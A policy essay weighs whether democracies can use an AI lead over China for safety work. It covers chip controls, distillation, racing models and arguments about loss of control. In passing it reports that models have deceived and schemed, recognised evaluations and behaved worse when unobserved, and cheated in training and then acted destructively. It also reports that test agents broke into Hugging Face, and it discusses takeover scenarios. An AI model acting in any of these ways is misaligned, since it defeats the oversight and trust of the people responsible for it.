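The US moved to close this loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to such data centres entirely. If that's true, renting helped a great deal to keep at least one Chinese lab close to the frontier. It's too early to know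 how well Washington can enforce the rule, since it must identify the real customers of foreign data centres.

To distil a rival's model, a lab sends it a large number of tasks, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the cost of hiring experts to write examples or finding good answers by trial and error. The lab doesn't get the stronger model's weights, so it can learn only from its answers. It still needs a fair amount of compute, which is why Anthropic thinks chip controls would make distillation harder too.

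On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It is standard for developers to distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the practice isn't illegal in itself. But that doesn't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic describes, or breaking terms of service that forbid customers to build competing models. Anthropic has asked for a law against distillation attacks, which suggests that the present law isn't clear.

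Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much distillation has helped them. In November Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government considered it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Kimi K3's uneven results are consistent with distillation, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be why it is weak at hacking. American companies try to stop their models from writing attacks for strangers, so Moonshot would have had fewer examples to copy. But Moonshot may also have put more effort into the skills that most customers want.

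**Publication.** Researchers publish papers, and some companies publish whole models. Even when a secretive lab releases a product, its rivals learn that such a product can be built and is worth the money. Export controls can't do much to stop this spread of knowledge.

A spy who stole a model's weights would get the whole model at once, without paying to train it. The spy would still need chips to run it, but far fewer than its developer needed to create it. Better models are also more valuable to steal. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the law require frontier developers to protect their weights and test their security regularly.

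Banning one Chinese company also wouldn't stop the others from catching up. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong, constantly changing labs in China.

### Building faster and denying chips

Because Chinese labs learn from each new American model, building faster also moves them forward. A simple calculation shows how this affects the lead. Suppose American labs improve their models by *v* points a month. Chinese labs improve theirs by *u* points a month through their own work, and copying closes a fraction *c* of the remaining gap each month. The gap then grows or shrinks until it settles at (*v* − *u*)/*c* points. Dividing by *v* gives the lead in months:

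lead = (1 − *u*/*v*) / *c*.

If *v* is 10, *u* is 4 and *c* is 10%, the lead is six months. The table shows what happens in the long run if one or two of these numbers change.

| Change | Lead | Speed at which both countries' models improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 10 points a month |
| American labs double their speed | 8 months | 20 |
| Chip controls halve Chinese labs' own speed | 8 months | 10 |
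| Better security halves the rate of copying | 12 months | 10 |
| American labs halve their speed | 2 months | 5 |
| Chip controls halve Chinese labs' own speed, and American labs halve theirs | 6 months | 5 |

Doubling American labs' speed produces the same lead as halving Chinese labs' own speed, but it also makes Chinese models improve twice as fast. Going faster has diminishing returns too. However fast American labs go, their lead can't exceed 1/*c*, which is ten months here, unless they reduce copying.

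The numbers are invented, and real copying is much less regular. A company could slow copying by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose revenue. Restricting access may not help for long, since within about five months a Zhipu model roughly matched the restricted Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits.

A more serious objection is that months might be the wrong unit for measuring a lead. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, each month will bring more progress, and an eight-month lead could mean a far larger difference in what the two countries' models can do. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the gap may already be widening for this reason. That would make a lead more valuable, which is the best argument for building quickly. But Chinese labs can use AI in their research too, and Anthropic says they already use American models for it.

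American labs still have to build to keep a lead. In the example, they would lose it altogether if they went no faster than Chinese labs could go alone. But they don't have to build as fast as possible, and the more Washington does to restrict China's access to chips and limit copying, the slower they can go without losing their lead.

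## A lead as time for safety work

Amodei wants democracies to use their lead over China for safety, and this is his main way of reconciling speed with caution. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", but he sees a way to slow it slightly. Democracies would deny China chips and chip-making equipment, delaying its progress towards powerful AI by a few years. They could then use this buffer to build AI more carefully, while still going fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". He doesn't think the delay could last longer, because China would eventually make its own chips.

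Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a more dramatic version of the argument in June 2024, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the greatest danger to come when AI systems took over AI research and compressed years of progress into months. The leader might then have to stop for six months to make sure it could trust its AI, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. A leader two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead this way, but he thought one only two months ahead would almost certainly keep racing. Anthropic similarly argues in the *2028* paper that a larger lead gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules for frontier AI.

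Proponents of a democratic lead are right that a close race leaves little time for safety work. A company whose rival is two weeks behind can't spend three months investigating a worrying test result and stay ahead. It's less clear how much time a realistic lead would provide, and whether anyone would use it for safety work.

### How much time a lead would buy

The American lead in 2026 was roughly four to eight months, so a six-month stop would use up most or all of it. Amodei also wants to win comfortably, which means keeping some of the lead in reserve. He doesn't say how much, but if it were six months, a leader eight months ahead could stop for only two.

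Anthropic also wants the lead for other purposes, such as deterring aggression, attracting allies and gaining leverage over Beijing. Democracies would lose some of these benefits if they gave up lead time for safety work. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, so American companies can't be giving up much of it.

In one respect, though, a lead may give more time than its length suggests. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, Chinese labs got 6 of their 10 points of monthly progress from copying. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would have less and less to copy, and would take about nine months to catch up. They might catch up sooner if they reacted, for example by raising more money once they saw a chance to lead, or if they stole the leader's unreleased models. Aschenbrenner thought that security at American labs was so poor in 2024 that China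 could take whatever it needed.

Nobody knows how much time safety work needs. Larsen, who helped write a July 2026 plan for an international slowdown, wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A buffer could make a great difference if a few extra months would be enough, but if Larsen is right, chip controls can't provide nearly enough time, since even Amodei expects them to delay China by only a few years.

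One of Aschenbrenner's reasons for dismissing a safety treaty is also a problem for his version of the argument. He thought that a lead of mere months might be militarily decisive, so each side would be too tempted to break the treaty. But the side in the lead would face much the same temptation when considering a voluntary delay, because it would be giving up months that might decide who dominates the world. Its rival would also have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before the delay ended, a danger that Aschenbrenner mentions in a footnote.

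### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of an AI race to make the relation between a lead and safety more precise. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

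A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an *e* of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The paper states how much safety the leader can choose and still stay ahead. It leaves out some steps, but the reasoning is short.

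1. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To beat it, the second team has to make up for its lower capability by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ.
2. If the second team does this, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of about *s* − Δ. Since success is worth 1, its expected payoff is also about *s* − Δ.
3. If the second team holds back, the leader wins, and the leader's AI works with probability *s*. That success is worth 1 − *e* to the second team, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
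4. The second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ. This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. The table gives some examples.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
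| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Doubling the lead helps exactly as much as halving enmity, so a policy that doubled both the lead and enmity would have no net benefit. Chip controls might be such a policy, since they lengthen the American lead but also give China more reason to resent it.

Only the second team's enmity matters in this calculation, because the leader is limited only by that team's choice between undercutting and holding back. In a race that the United States leads, the relevant enmity is therefore how much China would mind an American victory. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI should make China mind less, but his comparison of a country three years ahead to Marines facing medieval swordsmen should make it mind more.

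When enmity is low, the leader can give up even more than its lead. In the third row of the table, it is ahead by 0.2 but gives up 0.4 for safety. The second team could win by taking fewer precautions, but it prefers a rival's fairly safe AI to a more dangerous one of its own.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more competitors usually means a higher chance of disaster. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams.

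The model's most surprising result is that, with two teams, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if neither knows how capable either team is. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows that cutting a little more safety would put it ahead, while a team that doesn't know where it stands would only slightly improve its chances by doing so. This complicates the buffer argument, because a leader has to know that it is ahead before it can deliberately use its lead for safety work.

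The model leaves out a great deal:

- Each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can slow down after a warning sign.
- The lead is fixed. Rivals can't copy the leader or steal from it, and AI can't speed up its own development.
- Teams know exactly how dangerous their AI is. Real developers don't, and an overconfident one would take more risk than it meant to.
- A team gains nothing by winning early or by a large margin, so the leader always puts its whole advantage into safety.

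Because of the last assumption, the model can show how much safety work a leader can do without losing its lead, but not whether a real company would do that much, since customers and investors reward a company for being further ahead.

Later models change some of the results. *To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020) models a race with many rounds, in which developers can go faster by ignoring precautions but risk a setback or getting caught. When someone can win the race soon, those who ignore precautions tend to win, and society is worse off. When the race is long, society would be better off under some conditions if developers took more risks, so requiring every precaution can do harm. Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* and found that safety is easier to achieve when some developers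 have much more influence than others, because rules for a few of them can change how the rest behave.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect powerful AI soon, so Han's result about short races is the most relevant here. On their timeline, the incentive to skip precautions is strong, and someone would have to make sure the leader used its advantage for safety.

### Whether American companies would spend it

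The greatest obstacle to using a lead over China for safety work may be competition between American companies. A company that is eight months ahead of China but two months ahead of its nearest American rival would fall four months behind that rival if it paused for six months. The pause might then do little for safety, because the rival could continue development.

The racing model leads to the same conclusion if each rival has its own level of enmity, a refinement the paper suggests. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of another American company whose enmity is 0.5, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese lab whose enmity is 1. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.2 before the American company undercuts it, and up to 0.3 before the Chinese lab does. It is therefore limited to 0.2, and a larger lead over China wouldn't raise that limit.

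Amodei knows about this problem, and he says that a common legal framework combining industry standards and regulation can handle the race between companies in democracies. That is a good answer, but it means that companies can't provide the buffer by themselves. Chip controls would give the country a lead, and it would then need a law requiring all its leading developers to use that lead for safety work. The laws that Amodei praises in the essay mainly require transparency, so a company can comply with them fully and still go as fast as it likes.

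The government might not want to use the lead for safety work either. An official who agrees with Hegseth that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment would prefer to have stronger AI sooner.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, illustrates how much can depend on such a decision. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the world in AI, with China a few months behind. As AI takes over its research, OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is misaligned. The story then splits into two endings that start from roughly the same premises.

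In the race ending of AI 2027, the people in charge continue development because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain confirms that the model is misaligned, shuts it down and builds safer ones. To stay ahead of China in the meantime, the US government gives OpenBrain much of its American competitors' compute. Humanity survives, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

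The scenario's two endings show that the same lead is compatible with opposite decisions, though both endings are invented and aren't evidence about what people will do. In the slowdown ending, removing competition between American companies makes it easier to slow down, but it also leaves fewer people able to stop whoever is in charge. This way of achieving safety would worry anyone who doubts that democracies can be trusted with powerful AI.

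Slowing down is easier in *AI 2027* than it would be now, because OpenBrain has no close American rival. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two American rivals, each only a month behind. The project thought this was closer to the state of the industry at the start of 2026. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since put more hope in a verified deal between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox describe their plan for one, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040.

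### Faster progress in the same number of months

AI is also changing how much a developer can do in a month. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

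The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR calculated that scores on this index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. A substantial acceleration is likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

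Faster AI progress on both sides turns a lead of the same length into a larger capability gap, but it doesn't give the leader more time for safety work. If both sides go from improving by 10 points a month to 20, an eight-month lead grows from 80 points to 160, and the leader still has only eight months to study the stronger model.

Safety work can fall behind even if the lead stays the same, because faster development leaves less time to study each model. For example, suppose a company has an eight-month lead and needs four months to study each generation of models before it can safely train the next. If it could produce a generation every six months, the study would cause no delay. If it could produce one every three months, waiting for the study would use up one month of the lead each time, and the lead would last eight generations. If it could produce one every month, each wait would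 use up three months, and the lead would run out during the third generation.

This calculation assumes that AI doesn't speed up the safety work. It surely will to some extent, since AI can run tests and look for suspicious behaviour. If it speeds up safety research as much as everything else, the company will be no worse off than before. But METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and much safety work is harder to score, because a model that behaves well in every test might still behave badly in a situation nobody thought to test.

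The calculation also assumes that the rival accelerates just as much. If only the leader did, its lead would grow. If the leader improved by 20 points a month and the follower by 10, a lead of 80 points would become 140 after six months, and the follower would need fourteen months to cover that distance at its own speed. That would favour building quickly now and being careful later, but only if Chinese labs couldn't use AI to speed up their own research.

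How easily a leader could slow down again depends partly on what is causing the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling compute as well doubles it. If he is right, a company could slow down considerably by giving its researchers less compute, even if they kept using AI.

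### A commitment to spend the lead

Developers who intend to use a lead for safety work can say in advance when and how they will do it. Neither Amodei's January essay nor Anthropic's *2028* paper does this. Amodei writes that there is a "decent chance" that much more significant action will eventually be justified, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. He doesn't say what evidence would be enough. Anthropic's delay of its next training run is a better sign than a general promise, but outsiders need to see what a company does during a delay to know whether it is using its lead for safety.

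A useful commitment would specify at least four things:

- what would trigger it, such as a lead of a certain size or a particular failure in a safety test;
- how much time or compute the company would then give up;
- what the company would do with that time or compute;
- who would decide whether the trigger had occurred, and when normal work could resume.

For example, a company might promise to limit capabilities research to a fifth of its compute for three months if a model tried to evade oversight, and to return to normal only when outside evaluators agreed that the problem was fixed.

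Shifting compute away from capabilities research may be easier than stopping altogether. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record and disclose how they use their compute. In their example of a company that slows down, capabilities research falls from 66% of its compute to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. Such a company could keep earning money from its existing models.

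Outsiders can't yet check well whether a lead is being used for safety work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason for a developer trying to protect a lead, but the redactions make it harder for others to tell how the lead is being used.

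Anthropic has taken some steps in the other direction. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, published a snapshot of its own figures, and said it planned to give outside evaluators much more access. It also wrote that it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated on pace. This suggests that it would allocate its compute differently if its rivals slowed down too, and so that it isn't yet using as much of its lead for safety work as it would like.

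A company and its evaluators can disagree about whether the trigger has occurred, so it matters who decides. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If crossing that threshold had required Anthropic to slow down, a great deal of money would have depended on whose judgement counted.

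The best objection to a detailed commitment comes from Amodei, who says Anthropic's voluntary safety rules have shown how easy it is to draw lines that seem important in advance but turn out to be silly. A bad trigger could waste months of a lead on a harmless problem and leave less time for a serious one. This is a reason to let outside evaluators revise the trigger as they learn more, but not to let the company drop it on its own, since it will be most tempted to do so when a rival is catching up.

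## Consistency with warnings that AI could escape control

A lead can provide time for safety work, but that helps only if someone learns to control powerful AI before the time runs out. The companies that want democracies to lead have warned that this might not happen. If the danger is as serious as they believe, it isn't obvious why it should matter so much who builds the technology first.

### What the developers have warned

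In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of leading researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind (Altman, Amodei and Hassabis), according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The statement didn't explain how AI might cause extinction, so a signatory could have been thinking of engineered pandemics rather than loss of control. It also didn't call for a halt to AI development, though an open letter two months earlier had called for a six-month pause. Elon Musk signed that letter and founded an AI company the same year.

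Amodei was much more specific in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. The first risk he discusses is that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might have aims of its own. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. He argues that this could happen because developers have already seen AI models deceive, scheme and cheat, and because training a model is more like growing something than building it.

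Amodei also rejects the view that AI is bound to escape control. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a model that learns to pursue many goals will also learn to seek power. He thinks this argument rests on too many hidden assumptions, such as that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal.

He worries instead that a few of the many ways training goes wrong might produce behaviour that is both persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction. It might conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or that it is in a video game and must eliminate the other players to win. Developers can fix any one of these problems once they know about it, but he suspects that there are a great many and that some may become evident only when it is too late.

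Tests before release might miss dangerous behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it. Amodei also doubts that good AIs would reliably keep bad ones in check, because companies use similar training methods and their models might fail in similar ways.

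Anthropic describes three possible futures in *When AI builds itself*:

1. Progress levels off, perhaps because chips or energy run short, or because AI never acquires the judgement of a great researcher. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely.
2. AI does most of the work of developing AI, but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading here.
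3. AI becomes able to design and build its own successors. The pace of progress then depends on compute, and people mostly check the work.

Anthropic says it is least certain how alignment would turn out if AI built its own successors. The models might solve alignment themselves, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. Or the rare misalignment in today's models might compound with each generation, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

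Much depends on whether misalignment grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one important task out of a thousand. After ten generations, that rate would be almost 6% if each generation multiplied it by 1.5, but about 3 in 100,000 if each multiplied it by 0.7. Anthropic adds that people might not manage to build the tools they would need to find out which was happening.

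OpenAI has given similar warnings. In December 2025, it wrote that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that models are becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

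In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident fell far short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because people could still regain control without extreme cost. But it showed that a leading American developer can't always keep its agents within the limits it sets for them.

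### The objection

The objection to the leadership argument is that it does not matter who builds an AI system if nobody can control it. A democratic lead is supposed to be better because a democracy would put powerful AI to better use than an autocracy would. This assumes that the country that builds the AI can direct its use, and an AI that had escaped control would not follow the wishes of the United States or China.

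This is true, but it starts with an "if". Suppose that the chance of losing control is *L* whoever builds the AI, and that democratic control would be better than authoritarian control by an amount *V*. The expected benefit of having a democracy build it is then

(1 − *L*) × *V*.

If the probability of losing control of the AI (*L*) is 25%, who builds it still matters three-quarters as much as it would if control were certain. It stops mattering only if *L* is 100%. So a developer who thinks that loss of control is possible but not certain can consistently care who leads.

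The objection is stronger if *L* depends on how fast people build. A race might make both democratic control and loss of control more likely, and then the gain has to be worth the extra risk.

### Critics who think control is unlikely

Max Tegmark calls the entente a delusion in *The Hopium Wars*. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Developers will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to align or control it.
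2. Machines that are smarter than people and outside their control will take over by default.
3. If the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety.
4. Both sides therefore lose if either one reaches the finish line. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race", because in an arms race the winner at least ends up better off than the loser.

Tegmark's argument depends almost entirely on his claim that AGI will arrive before anyone can control it. He bases this on the state of research on AI control, which his group at MIT has worked on since 2017. He thinks most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company claiming to have a secret plan is lying, because a company with a real plan would share it so that its rivals could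 control their AI if they won the race.

That accusation goes too far, because a company might keep a real plan secret to avoid revealing how its models work. But Tegmark is right that even bitter rivals have a reason to share methods for controlling AI.

He also says that supporters of the entente accept that AI could take over the world, and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control". If so, he and Amodei disagree mainly about how likely it is that they would lose control.

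Tegmark would replace the entente with national safety standards. Companies could freely develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals, but they couldn't build AGI until they could give quantitative guarantees of its safety. He notes that regulators require a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year. An AI with a chance near 10% of causing a catastrophe would far exceed that limit.

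He expects countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. This is harder to believe about AGI because, unlike with medicines, governments may fear that a rival with laxer rules will conquer them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

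1. Developers grow AI models through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't simply choose a model's goals.
2. Training produces goals that match the intended ones only roughly, and the mismatch shows once circumstances change. Humans evolved a taste for sweet food because it supplied energy, and then invented sweeteners that supply almost none.
3. A superintelligence would pursue its strange goals far more effectively than people could resist, and would use up what they need to live.
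4. Developers would get only one attempt. They can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to take over, and the methods would then have to work the first time on AI that isn't.

If all four steps are right, the leadership argument fails completely, because an American victory would be no better than a Chinese one.

Amodei answers the claim about strange goals by citing Anthropic's research, which he says has found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from human writing. He says later training is thought mostly to select among these personas rather than create a new goal. This is encouraging evidence about today's models, but it may apply less to future models that learn mainly from long tasks instead of human writing.

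He has much less of an answer to the claim that developers get only one attempt, and he partly agrees with it. He thinks hidden flaws are especially likely to appear when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it can then do many more things, including deceive them. The remaining disagreement is about how sudden that change will be. Developers will have many chances to catch a flaw while it is still fairly harmless if each model is only slightly stronger than the last, but they may have only one chance if AI improves itself very quickly.

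Amodei accuses some pessimists of thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi objects that Amodei is narrowing the range of possible actions and attacking people who speak too plainly.

### An argument that needs no estimate of the risk

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous on the assumptions its supporters already hold. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

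An AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. The greater the military advantage an AI gives a country, the worse it would be to lose control of it.

The conditions that would give one state a decisive advantage also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, or could see what was coming and intervene. The first builder therefore gets a decisive advantage only if AI improves extremely fast, perhaps by improving itself. But fast improvement leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and methods that work on one model may fail on a much stronger one. A race makes this worse by giving states a reason to move resources from control to capabilities.

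This is a good argument against Aschenbrenner, who explicitly expects superintelligence to be decisive. It is weaker against someone who wants democracies to stay moderately ahead for ordinary defence, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The argument partly applies to Amodei, who fears a runaway advantage from AI that improves itself.

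Katzke and Futerman also deny that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The printed table has the last two numbers the wrong way round for the game that the text describes.)

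Suppose one state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, states need very little trust, and verification could be far from perfect. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be more than 50%. How much trust states need depends on what the winner of a race would gain, and so partly on whether it would keep control of its AI.

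### Sabotage

A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage also has a reason to sabotage the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

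Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals will keep pace with the leader if they can steal its research and models, and will have more reason to attack before the project is finished if they can't. The leader could avoid both outcomes only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, didn't know how close the project was, or thought they might win the race themselves. But if rivals have a good chance of winning, the race is so close that the leader has no spare time for safety. In a war game the paper cites, states that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

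An open attack on American data centres would risk nuclear war, so theft and quiet disruption seem much more likely. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that an American lead would be decisive, and they may not. But public claims that the country leading in AI could make other armies helpless give them a reason to believe it.

### The reply that careful work lowers the risk

The developers' best reply is that the chance of losing control isn't fixed. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that it is wrong to think of building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice", as some people do. He thinks the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

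If he is right, neither danger is a reason to ignore the other. Even someone who worries only about loss of control has a reason to care who builds powerful AI, because a careful developer might keep control of a system where a careless one would not.

Some evidence suggests that careful work helps. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it was a bad person, and began behaving destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help researchers understand the environments.

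AI can also do some of the safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ranged from 0%, how well the weak supervisor does alone, to 100%, how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two people reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and used about $18,000 of compute. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

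In both cases the researchers already knew what the problem was and could measure it. That doesn't help with flaws that nobody has noticed yet, which Amodei also worries about.

Amodei's reply is a reasonable defence of building frontier AI, but a poor defence of building it as fast as possible. If care lowers the risk and takes time, going faster raises the risk. He wrote in September 2026 that building AI too fast is "reckless" and that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable.

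Amodei may also apply different standards of evidence to the two dangers. In the January essay he is sceptical of "overly theoretical" arguments about misalignment, and wants stronger evidence before governments go much beyond requiring transparency. But when he discusses conquest by an autocracy, he relies on possibilities that he admits may not be feasible, such as AI that can find nuclear submarines. He says the stakes are too high to take the risk, which someone who fears misalignment could also argue.

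Amodei could answer that Anthropic already pays significant costs to reduce the risk of misalignment, and that he asks for more evidence only before imposing costs on others. But the export controls he strongly supports also impose costs on others, including American chipmakers.

### An illustrative comparison of three options

To see how the two dangers trade off, suppose that democratic control of powerful AI is worth 1, authoritarian control 0.2 and loss of control 0. If *L* is the chance of losing control, and *d* is the chance that democracies are in control if people keep control at all, an option scores

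(1 − *L*) × (*d* + 0.2 × (1 − *d*)).

All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Option | Chance of loss of control | Chance of democratic control otherwise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 25% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Hold back alone | 20% | 30% | 0.35 |
| Verified slowdown | 5% | 60% | 0.65 |

Holding back alone scores badly because others keep building. It reduces the chance of losing control only from 25% to 20% and gives up most of the chance of democratic control. Anthropic similarly writes that a pause by one lab would change who leads but achieve much less than a coordinated pause.

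Building fast and a verified slowdown are almost equally good, so a small change in the assumptions can reverse their order. If the chance of losing control when building fast is above about 30%, the slowdown is better. The slowdown is also better if building fast has a chance of just over 6% of provoking a war as bad as losing control.

The result depends just as much on how bad authoritarian control would be. If authoritarian control is worth more than about 0.34, the slowdown scores higher than building fast. If it is worth 0.9, holding back alone and building fast both score 0.74, and the slowdown scores 0.91.

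Someone might choose a number like 0.9 because dictatorships eventually fall, while extinction is permanent. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, took an extreme view of this kind. Katzke and Futerman quote his response to the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of humanity. Others think a permanent totalitarian state would be worse than extinction, so they would give it a negative value. At −0.5, building fast is better than the slowdown unless the chance of losing control is above about 55%.

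Katzke and Futerman give a simpler example, in which a state is about to develop superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. If the state considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. On the scale used in the table, it should wait if Chinese dominance is worth more than 0.5 (assuming that China would keep control of its AI). The example leaves out the option that Katzke and Futerman favour, which is for both countries to hold back.

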